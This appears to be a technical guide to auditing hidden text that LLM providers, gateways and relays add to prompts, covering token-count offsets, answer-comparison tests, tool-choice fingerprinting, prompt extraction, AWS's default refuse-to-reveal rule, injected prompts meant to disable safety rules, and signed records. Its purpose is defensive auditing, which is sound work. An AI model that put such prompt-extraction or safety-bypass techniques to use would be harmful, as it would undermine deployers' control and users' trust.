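OpenAI has since documented that at least one model, GPT-5.5, has the current date. In *Using GPT-5.5*, it tells developers to drop the date from their prompts because the model already has it in UTC, the world's reference time. They should add a date only if they need a different one, such as the user's local date or the day a policy takes effect. The guide doesn't give the hidden wording or explain how the date reaches the model.

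*Hosted web_search tool injects a UTC "current date" into the model context* (2026), a bug report, describes a date added to GPT-5.6's input when OpenAI's web search tool was attached. A developer ran the test on the evening of August 13 in Bogotá, when it was already August 14 in UTC, and gave the local date and time in the system message. When asked for the date with no tools attached, the model answered correctly, and the request used 61 input tokens. With the search tool attached, the model answered August 14 without searching, and the count rose to 4,497 tokens. When asked whether its input contained another date, the model quoted a sentence the developer hadn't written.

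Nothing the developer tried corrected the date, including stating that the developer's date was authoritative, repeating it after the user's message, adding the time zone, and using the tool's own location setting. In the terms of OpenAI's Model Spec, the date worked more like a hard rule than a default. The developer also had transcripts from real use in which the model put the wrong day in reminders. If the shoe shop had customers in Bogotá and attached web search, the model could tell a customer at 10 p.m. on the last day of the returns period that the period was over.

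It is less clear whether GPT-6 prompts get an automatic date. As of late November 2026, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* doesn't mention one. Neither did the guide to GPT-5.6, and that case is a good reason not to read much into the omission. OpenAI's Agents API, a service for running agents on OpenAI's servers, takes a different approach. According to the changelog, it gained periodic reminders of the current time in October, which are off unless the developer asks for them.

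The changelog has other entries that an auditor should follow up. GPT-6.2, from November 17, changes how the API handles the `instructions` field, one of the places where developers put standing instructions. A separate migration guide gives the details. A week later OpenAI released healthcare versions of several models, with names such as `gpt-6.2-astra-healthcare`. Each pairs an existing model with a harness for clinical questions and, for web searches, a special index of medical sources. These names look like model names, so an auditor could easily record one as a model and miss the harness. The changelog doesn't include the harness's instructions.

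Hidden text can also be wrong. In *gpt-5.4 system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, a developer reports that GPT-5.4 gave its knowledge cutoff as June 2024, attributed this to its system prompt, and wouldn't reliably state later facts, although its documented cutoff was August 31, 2025. Someone apparently from OpenAI reproduced the behavior, thought the platform's system prompt might be influencing it, and promised to raise it with the team. In *Stealth Model Swap?*, a user on the forum suspected a secret change of model because GPT-5.5 gave the same wrong month. A reply suggested that the model was either making it up or repeating a line in a system prompt. A wrong cutoff is weak evidence of a swap, because one mistaken sentence in a system prompt would produce the same answer.

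### Files, images and safety

OpenAI's file search tool lets a model look things up in documents, such as a shop's returns policy. In *TO OPENAI*, a developer complains that the tool's hidden instructions and reminders tell the model that the user provided or uploaded the files. The model might then thank a customer for sending a policy the customer has never seen, or treat the policy as the customer's claim about it. The developer wanted to choose this wording. The developer also objects to a safety message that OpenAI adds for images, blaming it for needless refusals in applications such as image editors, but gives no figures for either problem.

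Other safety measures act on the output and don't change the prompt. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* warns that automatic classifiers check for misuse in cybersecurity and biology as the model writes. They can block a reply or pause it for several seconds, and they sometimes interfere with legitimate work. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also monitors agents' work for signs of misalignment, meaning that the model is pursuing something its users don't want, and may stop a conversation for review. The inventory includes these measures because a deployer who sees a reply break off may otherwise spend days looking for a hidden instruction.

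### Managed agents

A managed agent service runs the harness as well as the model, so it can add much more text to the prompt than a plain model API. AWS is unusually open about what Amazon Bedrock Agents adds, and its *Advanced prompt templates* prints the default templates in full for models including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1.

In the Claude template, the deployer's instructions come first and AWS's guidelines follow. The model must think through the question before making a plan, must never assume a missing value when it calls a function, and must put its final answer between particular tags. It must never disclose its tools, and must always reply "Sorry I cannot answer" if anyone asks about its instructions, tools or prompt. An auditor who gets this reply from the shoe shop's agent might think the shop was hiding something, when the shop had only left a default in place.

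The template for Llama 3.1 and 3.2 has no such rule. If a shop moved its agent from Claude to Llama, the agent could become more willing to discuss its instructions, although nobody had edited them.

AWS divides an agent's work into steps with separate templates. The main step, orchestration, is on by default for all models. A step that writes answers from the deployer's documents is on by default for all models except Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and the steps before and after the main work are off by default. AWS's *Enhance agent's accuracy using advanced prompt templates in Amazon Bedrock* also mentions payload referencing, which shortens the conversation history when the same material appears repeatedly. This is on by default for the main agent when several agents work together.

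Deployers can see and edit the text. According to AWS's *Configure advanced prompts*, they do this in the agent's working draft, where each step has a tab and a switch called "Override template defaults". They can also switch a step off. If they switch off orchestration, AWS sends the user's raw input to the model without the template. This probably removes the deployer's instructions too, since they normally reach the model through a placeholder in that template.

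OpenAI's Agents API, in public beta since September 2026, runs the harness from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It condenses long conversations, and since October 30 it has done so in the background by default. Setting `compaction.async` to false makes the agent wait while the conversation is condensed, but doesn't turn condensing off.

### The inventory

The entries below give the defaults for an ordinary deployment. "Operator" means whoever configures the gateway.

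| Layer | What happens to the request | Default | Documented? | How to switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway: OpenRouter | Removes or shortens the middle | On for context windows of 8,192 tokens or less | Yes | Set the plugin's `enabled` to false |
| Gateway: LiteLLM | Removes unsupported settings | Off (returns an error) | Yes | Operator leaves `drop_params` off |
| Gateway: LiteLLM with Headroom | Compresses the prompt | Off until the operator sets it up | Yes | Operator leaves `default_on` off or removes it |
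| Gateway: Kong, Apache APISIX | Adds messages at the start or end | Off until the operator writes them | The feature, but not the operator's text | Operator removes the plugin |
| Host: Qwen-2.5 template | Adds a default system prompt | On if there is no system prompt | In the template file | Send a system prompt |
| Host: Llama 3.1 template | Adds a knowledge cutoff and a date | On | In the template file | Edit the template, or supply the right date |
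| Provider: Anthropic | Adds a prompt for tool use | On if the request includes tools | Yes | Send no tools |
| Provider: OpenAI, GPT-5 series | Adds a date and, by users' accounts, style rules | On in the cases developers tested | The date, for GPT-5.5 | None that developers had found by February 2026 |
| Provider: OpenAI web search | Adds about 4,400 tokens, including a UTC date | On with the tool, in a GPT-5.6 test | Apparently not the date | Leave out the tool |
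| Agent service: AWS | Wraps the deployer's instructions in a template | On | Yes, with the text | Override the template |
| Agent service: OpenAI Agents API | Condenses long conversations | On, in the background | Yes | `compaction.async` changes only the timing |

Each row needs the date it was last checked. For rows that depend on an operator's settings, the auditor should attach the actual configuration, because "off by default" doesn't show what a particular company did.

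### Convenience and control

OpenAI gave its fullest explanation of these additions for a much older model. In *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, someone writing for the company confirms that it added a sentence about the knowledge cutoff to developers' system messages for GPT-4o mini. Without this sentence, the model was more likely to make mistakes about events of the past year. OpenAI wanted the model to "just work", and the extra tokens were cheap, so it added the sentence itself instead of documenting the problem and hoping that every developer would read about it and do so.

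Some businesses benefit from this approach. Watermelon, which sells customer-service chatbots, presents GPT-5's knowledge of the date as a feature because it lets a chatbot count the days between two dates or understand "next week". A shop with a returns deadline would find this useful. Watermelon also tells customers that the chatbot will obey an instruction to answer as if it were always 2030. But it recommends GPT-5 mini for most uses, and that model rejected the developer's date in the February test, so a customer who relies on such an instruction should test it first.

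The developers who object mostly have products that already handled these things. Some track local time themselves, and a higher-priority UTC date overrides it. If an application supplies recent news or documents, a line about an old knowledge cutoff can lead the model to reject information it has just received. One developer in the *TO OPENAI* thread couldn't get code blocks from GPT-5 without a special system prompt. Another pointed out that a date near the top of the prompt changes at midnight UTC. The provider then can't reuse its earlier processing of the text after the date, so everyone's first requests of the day could cost more. The complaints are plausible, but nobody in the thread measured the cost.

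Providers could include the date by default for beginners and make it easy to turn off, which would satisfy most people in both groups. OpenAI's optional time reminders and AWS's editable templates show that providers can offer this kind of control. Providers have a reason not to let every customer remove safety text, but that doesn't justify leaving the date undocumented. In the GPT-4o mini thread, OpenAI's representative called the lack of documentation "a miss" and proposed a page listing every change the company makes to prompts. In August 2026, the developer in Bogotá was still asking OpenAI to document one of those changes.

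## Testing a service for hidden instructions from outside

An auditor who can't see how a host or gateway is set up can still check the model's answers and the reported input token count for signs of a hidden instruction. The token count is the better place to start because checking it costs a few cents and requires only simple subtraction.

### The arithmetic of hidden text

Let T(x) be the number of tokens in a text x. Suppose a service puts the same hidden text s in front of every prompt u. The number of input tokens it reports is then

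T(s) + T(u)

The auditor can compute T(u) by running the model's public tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and chat template on their own computer. Subtracting T(u) from the reported number leaves T(s), the token-count offset. The offset doesn't depend on u, so it should be the same for a one-line question and a page of text. A constant offset of 40 suggests about 40 tokens of added text, or around 30 English words.

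This doesn't work if the model's tokenizer is secret, or if nobody knows which model the service runs. In either case, the auditor can send the same prompts to two services. If both use the same tokenizer, T(u) cancels out, and their token counts differ by T(s₁) − T(s₂), where s₁ and s₂ are the hidden texts on the two services. This difference is also constant, but the auditor learns less from it, because a difference of 75 could mean 75 hidden tokens on one service and none on the other, or 475 and 400.

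Xi (2026), in *Auditing Anonymous AI Models*, used such differences to identify Ox Alpha, a model that appeared on OpenRouter on August 20, 2026 without its maker's name. Six days later the Chinese company Zhipu AI revealed that it was GLM-5.3-Flash. Xi then sent the public version some of the prompts that Ox Alpha had already answered:

| Text sent | Tokens reported for Ox Alpha | Tokens reported for GLM-5.3-Flash | Difference |
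|---|---|---|---|
| Short question in Chinese | 102 | 27 | 75 |
| Short question in English | 102 | 27 | 75 |
| Long text in Chinese | 198 | 123 | 75 |
| Long text in English | 197 | 122 | 75 |

The public model's token counts were the same through OpenRouter and through Zhipu's own service. Ox Alpha's input was therefore 75 tokens longer than the public model's, if the reported counts were accurate. The public model identified itself as GLM when asked, while Ox Alpha did not, so the extra text probably included an instruction to keep its maker secret, although the counts can't confirm this.

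The arithmetic depends on several assumptions, the first being that the host reports its counts honestly. Xi built a proxy that claimed to offer GLM-5.3, sent the requests to another company's model, Kimi, and rewrote the counts to match GLM-5.3's. The difference from the real GLM-5.3 was zero on every prompt. Only the answers, which named the model as Kimi, revealed the swap. An honest host might also leave its own additions out of the count, for instance if it doesn't charge for them. An offset of zero is therefore weak evidence that nothing was added.

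Token boundaries also have to be stable. Tokenizers merge neighboring characters, so joining two texts can change the number of tokens where they meet. Chat templates normally prevent this by putting control tokens between messages. But if a gateway pastes a sentence directly onto the customer's question, the offset could vary slightly between prompts.

The auditor also needs the right tokenizer and template. The template's markers count as tokens, so an auditor with an outdated copy could find a constant offset on a service with no hidden instructions.

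Finally, the hidden text has to stay the same, which it won't if it contains search results or details about the customer. A service that cuts long prompts will also produce an uneven offset, because its count will stop rising as the prompt gets longer. An uneven offset therefore doesn't rule out hidden text. According to Xi, it means that the tokenizers differ, the hidden text varies or someone has altered the counts.

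### When the offset is one token

Wang and colleagues ran the test on OpenRouter, which listed 358 endpoints. They could calculate the correct count for only 84 of these. They scanned 75, all open chat models, sending each endpoint four short messages three times each. On 33 of the 75 (44%), the reported count differed from the count under the model's official template.

It would be easy to misread that 44% as the share of services with hidden instructions. Only nine endpoints had a constant positive offset:

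| Endpoint | Extra tokens |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 12 |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 7 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 6 |
| Llama-3-70B, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen3-14B, GLM-4.5V | 1 each |

The other 24 reported fewer tokens than the official template would produce, gave different counts for identical messages, or were uneven in some other way. One of these, for the safety model Llama Guard 4, gave counts that varied but were too high on average, possibly because the host added text to only some requests.

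Wang and colleagues describe all nine constant offsets as hidden prompts, but this is too strong for the five endpoints with one extra token. One token can hardly contain an instruction, and a line break or a repeated start-of-text marker would have the same effect on the count. Offsets of 6 to 12 tokens could be a sentence such as "You are a helpful assistant" or a few formatting markers.

Even the offset of 25 tokens may be harmless, because the host may have used Meta's Llama template unchanged. That template includes lines for the knowledge cutoff and date, which come to about 25 tokens with the markers around them. The researchers left these lines out of their own count because a host may legitimately omit them.

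### Why short prompts aren't enough

All the messages in that scan were about 20 tokens or shorter. Short prompts are risky when the auditor isn't sure which model is responding, because different tokenizers often split a short question into a similar number of tokens.

Xi found three such false matches while trying to identify Ox Alpha. The table gives the difference between Ox Alpha's count and each candidate's.

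| Candidate | Difference on short prompts | Range over 20 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 (the right family) | 75 | 75 |
| Step 3.7 Flash | 75 | 69 to 77 |
| Hy3 | 72 | 68 to 77 |
| Kimi K3 | About 2 | −1 to 5 |

An auditor who stopped after three short questions could have accepted all four candidates. Xi therefore requires exactly the same difference on every prompt, including at least one long text in Chinese and one in English. Meeting this requirement isn't proof, since two tokenizers could in principle agree on every text in the set, but the requirement excluded every wrong candidate in this case.

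The rule applies only to prompts that give stable counts. One prompt gave a count of 105 tokens on Ox Alpha, then 20 when Xi repeated it. The count was 30 both times on the GLM models. The count of 105 fits the usual difference of 75, but a fixed addition can't explain the count of 20, which is below the GLM count. Xi discarded this prompt, which is reasonable for identifying a tokenizer. An auditor looking for hidden instructions should investigate it, because the service may have handled the two requests differently.

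The token test is one part of a longer protocol. An auditor first uses archived pages to find how the platform described the service at launch, then searches the current catalog for models with matching specifications. For Ox Alpha, six of 422 models matched on context window and maximum answer length. The auditor next compares token counts, then checks behavior, such as whether the model can read images. By August 23, Xi's measurements pointed to the GLM-5.3 line, and Zhipu confirmed this in an announcement three days later. However, this is the only case in which Xi completed the whole protocol before the model's identity was known.

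### Thousands of extra tokens

Relays can produce much larger offsets than those on OpenRouter. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 relays that sold access to GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Five of them reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official services did for identical requests.

On one question, OpenAI's own service reported 36 tokens for GPT-6 Astra, while two relays reported 4,416 and another reported 4,418. All three relays marked 4,224 of these tokens as cached (reused from an earlier request), as would happen with a long, fixed system prompt. A relay selling Claude Opus 5 had the largest surplus, about 59,500 tokens. Its answers mentioned disabled tools, as if the request had passed through a coding assistant's harness.

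The relay may also have changed the numbers without adding any text, since it controls both the bill and the reported token count, including the cached portion. Wu and colleagues could check account balances at six relays, and at all six the charges matched the reported tokens to the cent. One of the six had a large surplus, so its customers were paying for the extra tokens, though 4,224 cached tokens at its price for GPT-6 Astra cost less than a tenth of a cent. A bill that matches the reported count can't establish whether the model received 4,416 tokens or 36.

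The same study found no confirmed injections, meaning harmful additions to the model's answer, in 3,332 responses. The researchers asked for code and setup help, then checked the answers for suspicious packages, commands and web addresses. They didn't look for instructions added to the input, so the result doesn't rule out hidden prompts. A relay could add thousands of tokens of instructions and still return safe code.

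A second round, 11 to 18 days later, gave somewhat different results. The researchers had also asked factual and reasoning questions, and flagged a relay's model if its accuracy differed enough from the official model's. Of the 35 combinations of relay and model tested twice, seven gained or lost a flag. Some of these changes were probably noise, because three of the five lost flags had been based on small differences in accuracy. But one relay's GPT-6 Astra went from slightly more accurate than the official model to 25 percentage points less accurate, and it sometimes answered that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded. Four relays also returned a total of 30 calls to a tool that the requests had disabled in the first round, but none did so in the second.

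A test of a relay is therefore evidence about the days when the auditor ran it. The researchers didn't choose the 20 relays at random, so their results don't show how common these problems are. But the results give the shoe shop a good reason to repeat its tests and to save the official service's counts each time for comparison.

### Comparing answers with a trusted copy

If the token count is missing or unreliable, an auditor can compare the service's answers with those from a trusted copy of the model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turns this comparison into a statistical test. The auditor assumes that both sources give the same answers with the same probabilities, then checks whether the evidence is strong enough to reject that assumption.

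Models usually choose their words with some randomness, so two answers to one prompt will differ even if nobody has changed anything. The test takes this into account by measuring how much answers agree, position by position. Let A be the average agreement between two answers from the trusted copy, B the average between two answers from the service, and C the average between one answer from each. The distance between the two sources is

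A + B − 2C

Suppose answers match in 30 positions on average, whichever sources they come from. The distance is then 30 + 30 − 60, or zero. If answers from different sources instead match in only 22 positions, the distance is 30 + 30 − 44, or 16. To check whether 16 could be a coincidence, the auditor can repeatedly shuffle the answers between the two groups and recalculate the distance. If shuffled groups almost never produce a distance that large, the sources probably differ.

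The test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models that the researchers had compressed or watermarked, using about 10 answers to each of 25 prompts. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial endpoints offering Meta's Llama models, for less than a dollar per audit, and 11 differed from the models Meta had released. The test couldn't show what had caused the differences, and those services have probably changed since.

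*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that requires only one answer from the service for each prompt, but the auditor must run the trusted copy locally. For each of 100 prompts, the copy generates 100 answers. It then scores every answer, including the service's, by how high each token ranks among the copy's predictions for the next token. If the service runs the same model in the same way, its answer's score is equally likely to fall anywhere among the copy's 100 scores. If the service's scores keep falling near one end, the model or the way the service runs it is different.

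Both tests reliably detected hidden prompts that Zhu and colleagues had added, which were meant to make a model ignore its safety rules. But a difference in the answers doesn't show that the host has substituted another model. If the shoe shop's host runs the right model and adds "Answer in a friendly tone," the answers will change, and an auditor who treats any change as a swap will wrongly accuse the host.

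Even trivial differences can cause this mistake. When Zhu and colleagues tested the Mistral model on Hugging Face's service, Gao and colleagues' test reported a difference in every trial. The service had left out the space at the start of each answer. After the researchers restored the space, the test reported a difference in about 21% of trials.

### Comparing choices of tools

Wang and colleagues designed AgentProv to identify a model even if someone has added a prompt. It offers the model several tools that do the same job and records which one the model picks. For instance, a request to schedule a team meeting comes with four tools called `create_event`, `schedule_meeting`, `add_event` and `book_calendar_event`, all with the same description. Models tend to pick some tools more often than others, so the auditor sends 20 such requests 50 times each, changing the order of the tools, and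 compares how often the service and a trusted copy of the model choose each tool.

To measure false alarms, the researchers took five small open models and changed only the system message. They used a single space, "You are a helpful assistant.", and a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens, which gave 15 combinations of model and message. Because the model never changed, any report of a different model was a false alarm. AgentProv gave a false alarm in one of the 15 cases (7%), compared with 10 (67%) for the test from Gao and colleagues and eight (53%) for the one from Zhu and colleagues.

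A single space caused Gao and colleagues' test to give misleading results on three of the five models. An offset of one token is therefore poor evidence of a hidden instruction, but it could still distort a comparison of answers.

AgentProv's advantage looks real, but the experiment was so small that one more mistake would have raised its error rate from 7% to 13%. In a separate experiment with six models, AgentProv made no mistakes when the researchers added a general safety prompt. But it wrongly reported a different model in two of six cases when they added an agent wrapper, which told the model to make one correctly formatted call from a fixed list of tools. In both conditions, Gao and colleagues' test was wrong in four of six cases and Zhu and colleagues' test in all six. The wrapper is more relevant to a shop whose chatbot looks up orders, because the chatbot's requests already contain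 instructions about tools.

Tests that are bad at identifying models are useful for finding hidden instructions because they react to added text. If the answers differ but the tool choices match, the most likely explanation is the same model with a different prompt, especially if there is also a positive token-count offset. Four of the nine live endpoints that Wang and colleagues examined roughly fit this pattern, but three of those four had only one extra token, and nobody outside the hosts knows how the endpoints were set up.

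A match doesn't rule out that the service occasionally swaps in another model. In one experiment, AgentProv no longer detected that GPT-4o-mini was replacing GPT-4o once half of the requests went to GPT-4o.

All three tests need a trusted copy of the model. When auditing a reseller of a closed model, the auditor can use the developer's own service as the reference for AgentProv or Gao and colleagues' test. This doesn't work for Zhu and colleagues' test, which requires running the model locally. If the developer adds its own hidden prompt, that prompt becomes part of the reference, so the comparison won't reveal it.

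An auditor can detect one kind of hidden instruction without any copy. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied services that secretly make answers longer, which raises the bill (*The More It Says, the More You Pay*). The auditor asks each question twice, once as it stands and once with a request for a longer answer. The request lengthens the answer a lot on a normal service, but much less if the service has already told the model to write at length.

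This method caught the manipulation 85.1% of the time on average in tests with four open models, with a false-alarm rate below 2%. It flagged seven of 15 live services. But Chen and colleagues count any undisclosed change that lengthens answers as an attack, even if the provider made it to improve quality. The manipulations they tested made answers more than ten times as long on average, so the method could easily miss a hidden request for slightly more detail.

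### Asking the model for its instructions

The most direct method is to ask the model to repeat its instructions. This sometimes works, at least in part, as it apparently did when users extracted GPT-5's hidden date and style settings. A successful attempt gives the auditor specific wording, which no statistical test can supply, but the auditor still has to judge how far to trust it.

A model asked for its system prompt can invent one, or repeat the real text incompletely or in altered form. Repeating the question in new sessions, from different accounts and in different words, helps to filter out inventions. An odd phrase that keeps coming back word for word is better evidence than a general sentence about being helpful, which any model could make up. The auditor shouldn't include the suspected wording in the question, since the model may adopt it.

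The auditor should also check whether wording that looks like a hidden prompt came from their own request. In tests by Wu and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 on one of the relays mentioned an instruction not to search the web. The researchers had put that instruction in their own requests to both the relay and the official service.

The token-count offset is another way to check instructions that the model recites. If the model recites 400 tokens of instructions but the offset is 75, either the recitation or the count is wrong. If the offset is also 400, the recited text is much more credible, though the match doesn't confirm every sentence.

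An auditor who has a complete candidate prompt can also test whether the service uses it. *Has My System Prompt Been Used?* introduces Prompt Detective, a method that compares groups of answers a model gives under different system prompts. The auditor could run a trusted copy of the model with the candidate prompt and see whether its answers match the service's. The auditor could test a prompt that a company has published in the same way. But small edits to a prompt may hardly affect the answers, so a match can't establish the exact wording.

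Failing to extract a prompt proves very little about whether one exists. According to Xi, people tried about 300 times to get Ox Alpha to identify itself and got no credible result, although its token counts suggested that it had extra instructions. Deployers can also buy or build defenses against extraction. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) cites several published ones, including filters and a system called PromptKeeper. Some refusals are only defaults, like the one AWS includes in its template for Claude agents.

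Even if the model recites the hidden text accurately, the auditor still doesn't know whether the gateway or the host added it. The auditor can narrow this down by sending the same request through the gateway and directly to the host. If the text and the offset appear only when the request goes through the gateway, the gateway or something behind it probably added the text.

### From measurements to a verdict

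For the shoe shop, a reasonable order of work is this:

1. Read the service's documentation and list the additions it discloses. Check that its terms allow testing.
2. Choose a reference: the official template and a local copy for an open model, or the developer's own service for a reseller. Use the same model version and settings on both sides.
3. Start with no tools and no system prompt. Send at least five texts three times each, including long ones in English and Chinese. Save the complete responses with their dates.
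4. Calculate the offset for each text. Some services list cached tokens separately from other input, and the auditor has to add them up first.
5. Compare a constant offset with the documented additions. With a Claude model, for example, the auditor can attach a tool and see whether the count rises by about the documented size of Anthropic's tool prompt, plus the tool's own description.
6. If an offset remains unexplained, or if there is no usable count, compare the answers and the choices of tools with the reference.
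7. Ask the model for its instructions in several new sessions, and check any result against the offset.
8. Repeat the whole test about two weeks later, with fresh results from the reference.

The table gives the strongest conclusion that each result supports.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| A constant offset that matches a documented addition | The service probably makes the addition it describes |
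| A constant offset of one token | The formatting or the counting differs; this isn't evidence of an instruction |
| A large, constant, unexplained offset | The service adds text or changes its counts |
| The same offset, and a recited text of the same length that recurs across sessions | The service probably adds text similar to the recited one |
| Answers differ, choices of tools match, and the offset is more than a token or two | Probably the same model with added text |
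| Answers and choices of tools both differ | The model, the wrapper or the settings may differ |
| No offset, and both comparisons match | The test found no sign of added text, but can't exclude it |
| Counts are missing or unstable, and there is no trusted reference | Cannot tell |

"Cannot tell" is also the right answer when results conflict and a repeat test doesn't settle them. Xi gave that answer about who made Aurora, an anonymous model that was no longer available to test, because the main clue was a context window of 128,000 tokens, which was common at the time. An auditor who cannot tell should list the missing information, such as the gateway's configuration or the host's template, and ask the operator for it.

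## Keeping records that show what the model was told

If a customer complains in March about an answer the chatbot gave in December, the deployer needs a record from December. The contents of that record depend on where in the system the deployer made it.

### Where to record

| Recording point | Who can do it | What the record contains | Later changes it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the application | Deployer | The deployer's own prompt and the customer's question | Everything the framework, gateway and host do |
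| After the framework, as the request leaves the network | Deployer | The complete outgoing request, with tool descriptions and settings | Changes by the gateway and the host |
| At the gateway, on the way out | Gateway operator | The request as the gateway forwards it | The host's template, default settings and added messages |
| At the host, after the chat template | Host | The string of tokens the model reads | None |

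Most deployers should record at the second point, because it is the last point they control. The application's record is also worth keeping, because comparing the two shows what the framework added. If the shoe shop had bought its chatbot ready-made, only the vendor could make the second record, and the shop would need to ask for it in the contract.

A gateway operator should save each request as it arrives and again as it leaves. Comparing the two copies shows what the gateway changed. An organization that runs LiteLLM itself can do this, but a relay's customer depends on the relay to do it.

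The host's record is the most complete, although it doesn't show which layer added what. A deployer that runs an open model on its own servers can make this record itself. Customers of a commercial host should keep the ID that comes with each response, because the host's staff may need it to find its record of the request.

### The minimum record

For each request, a deployer should save at least the following:

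- the final request as it left the deployer's network, or hashes of its parts
- the tool descriptions, and any rule about which tools the model may use
- the destination address, the model name requested and the model name returned
- all settings, including those the framework added
- the versions of the prompt file, framework, installed packages and gateway configuration
- the chat template's version, or "not disclosed"
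- the reported token counts, with cached and reasoning tokens listed separately
- the full response and its ID
- the time in UTC

A hash is a short fingerprint of a text. SHA-256, a common method, turns a text of any length into 64 characters, and changing one letter of the text produces a completely different result. Comparing two hashes therefore shows whether the texts are the same. A shop that saved only hashes would discover that its system prompt had changed but would have no way to find the new sentence.

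The shop should therefore keep the full text of system prompts and tool descriptions. They usually contain little customer data, and if they rarely change, the shop needs to store only one copy of each version. The shop should also hash the parts of a request separately, because a single hash of the whole request would change with every customer's question.

Suppose the shop sends its chatbot the same request every morning from a test account: "Please start a return for my boots." The table compares two of the resulting records, with invented values and shortened hashes.

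| Field | November 3 | November 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Recording point | After the framework | After the framework |
| Time (UTC) | 09:00:04 | 09:00:03 |
| Destination | gateway.example | gateway.example |
| Model requested / returned | model-x / model-x | model-x / model-x |
| Settings | Up to 400 output tokens | Up to 400 output tokens |
| Tool rule | Model may choose | Model may choose |
| Prompt file | Version 12 | Version 12 |
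| Framework | 2.3.0 | 2.4.0 |
| Other packages | List 8 | List 8 |
| Gateway configuration | Version 31 | Version 31 |
| Chat template | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| System prompt hash | 7be2… | c409… |
| Tool descriptions hash | 51fa… | 51fa… |
| Messages hash | 0d83… | 0d83… |
| Input tokens (cached) | 641 (0) | 650 (0) |
| Output tokens (reasoning) | 8 (0) | 12 (0) |
| Response ID | r-1182 | r-2067 |
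| Response | "What is your order number?" | "I've started a return for your latest order." |

The system prompt's hash changed although the prompt file did not. The engineer retrieves both stored prompts and runs an ordinary text comparison, which marks the new line with a plus sign:

```
  Follow the returns policy.
  Confirm the order number before starting a return.
+ Make reasonable assumptions instead of asking questions.
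```

The framework upgrade probably introduced this line. The input also grew by nine tokens, about the length of the line, so there is no sign that the gateway or the host made a second change. If the input had grown by 49 tokens, the other 40 would have come from the gateway or the host, or from a change in how the host counts tokens. The shop would still need an ablation to show that the new line caused the new answer.

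### What ordinary tracing leaves out

Many companies already collect traces, but these may not contain the prompts. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for traces, specifies which details of a model call software should record. As of April 2026, its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* left out system instructions, messages, responses and tool descriptions unless someone turned them on. The default trace has the model's name, the main settings and the token counts, so in the shop's example it would show the nine extra tokens but not the sentence itself.

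OpenTelemetry's reasons are that this text is often sensitive and large, and that companies may want to give different people access to customer data and technical data. For production systems with sensitive data or a lot of traffic, it recommends storing the text separately and putting only a reference in the trace.

Turning on the option to record system instructions may not be enough to show what the model was told. If a provider accepts system instructions as part of the message list, OpenTelemetry puts them under `gen_ai.input.messages` rather than `gen_ai.system_instructions`. An auditor who checks only the second field could wrongly conclude that there was no system prompt. OpenTelemetry also allows software to shorten or filter messages before saving them, and tracing systems often keep only a sample of runs. A company can avoid the sampling problem by storing the text separately,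 because under OpenTelemetry's rules the upload step should run even for requests left out of the sample.

Two of the shop's services could also record the same information under different names, because OpenTelemetry tells libraries that used version 1.36.0 or earlier of its rules to keep their old format until a developer opts in to the new one. OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* page now contains only a notice that the rules have moved to a separate repository, so an engineer should check both the rules there and the version the installed library follows.

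LangChain's tracing service, LangSmith, records Deep Agents' model calls. It also traces lifecycle hooks, code that the middleware can run at set moments, such as before the agent starts. Since version 0.7.9, LangChain's built-in middleware has left the hooks' inputs empty in LangSmith, although the trace still contains their outputs.

An auditor can therefore read the request in the model call but can't directly compare a hook's input with its output. An empty input in a trace isn't evidence that the component received nothing. If a summary has replaced the customer's message about the split sole, the auditor may have to identify the component responsible by reading the outputs in order. The setting doesn't apply to LangChain's general middleware, such as the component that pauses for human approval, or to a developer's own components unless they adopt it.

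### Making a record hard to dispute

The shop could edit any of these records afterwards, so a customer or gateway in a dispute with the shop has no particular reason to trust them. A simple remedy is a hash commitment, in which the shop hashes each record when creating it and gives the hash to someone independent, such as an auditor. If the shop later produces the record, the auditor hashes it again and compares the two hashes. A match proves that the shop hasn't changed the record since handing over the hash. A hash kept only in the shop's own database proves much less, because the shop could replace both the record and the hash.

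This takes nobody's cooperation except the auditor's, but it doesn't show that the record was accurate in the first place or that the gateway forwarded the request unchanged. Guan (2026), in *AEX*, proposes a way to cover the rest of the route:

1. The shop's software puts the request into a standard form, so that spacing and the order of fields don't matter, and hashes it, preferably with a random number.
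2. Any gateway that rewrites the request signs a receipt containing the hash before the change, the hash after it and a label for the type of change.
3. The service that returns the answer signs the hashes of the original request, the rewritten request and the response.
4. The shop recomputes the hashes of what it sent and received, and checks that the receipts link the original request to the rewritten one.

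The receipts don't contain the rewritten text. If the gateway's operator later provides that text, the auditor can check it against the hash. If the operator refuses, the auditor has only a label such as "normalize-openai-chat/v1". Guan's method can also record that certain fields were absent from the request. If the shop sent no tools, the hash can cover that absence, and any tools the gateway quietly added would cause a mismatch.

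Guan states that AEX doesn't prove there were no hidden prompts. A host could sign every hash correctly and still add today's date before the model reads the text. The scheme also depends on trusting the signer, who can sign a false statement.

### Signatures from the provider

A provider can also sign what its model returns, which stops a relay from changing the answer on the way back. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme called sign-c. A small program in front of the model signs the model's tool calls and the reason it stopped writing, together with a hash of the request. A second small program, on the customer's side, checks the signature before the customer's software runs any tool.

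Suppose the shop's model calls the refund tool for $20, and a relay changes the amount to $200. The signature no longer matches, so the shop's software doesn't issue the refund. Removing the signature wouldn't help the relay, because the software has a list of providers that sign their responses and rejects unsigned ones from them. In the tests, sign-c caught every altered response and rejected no genuine ones.

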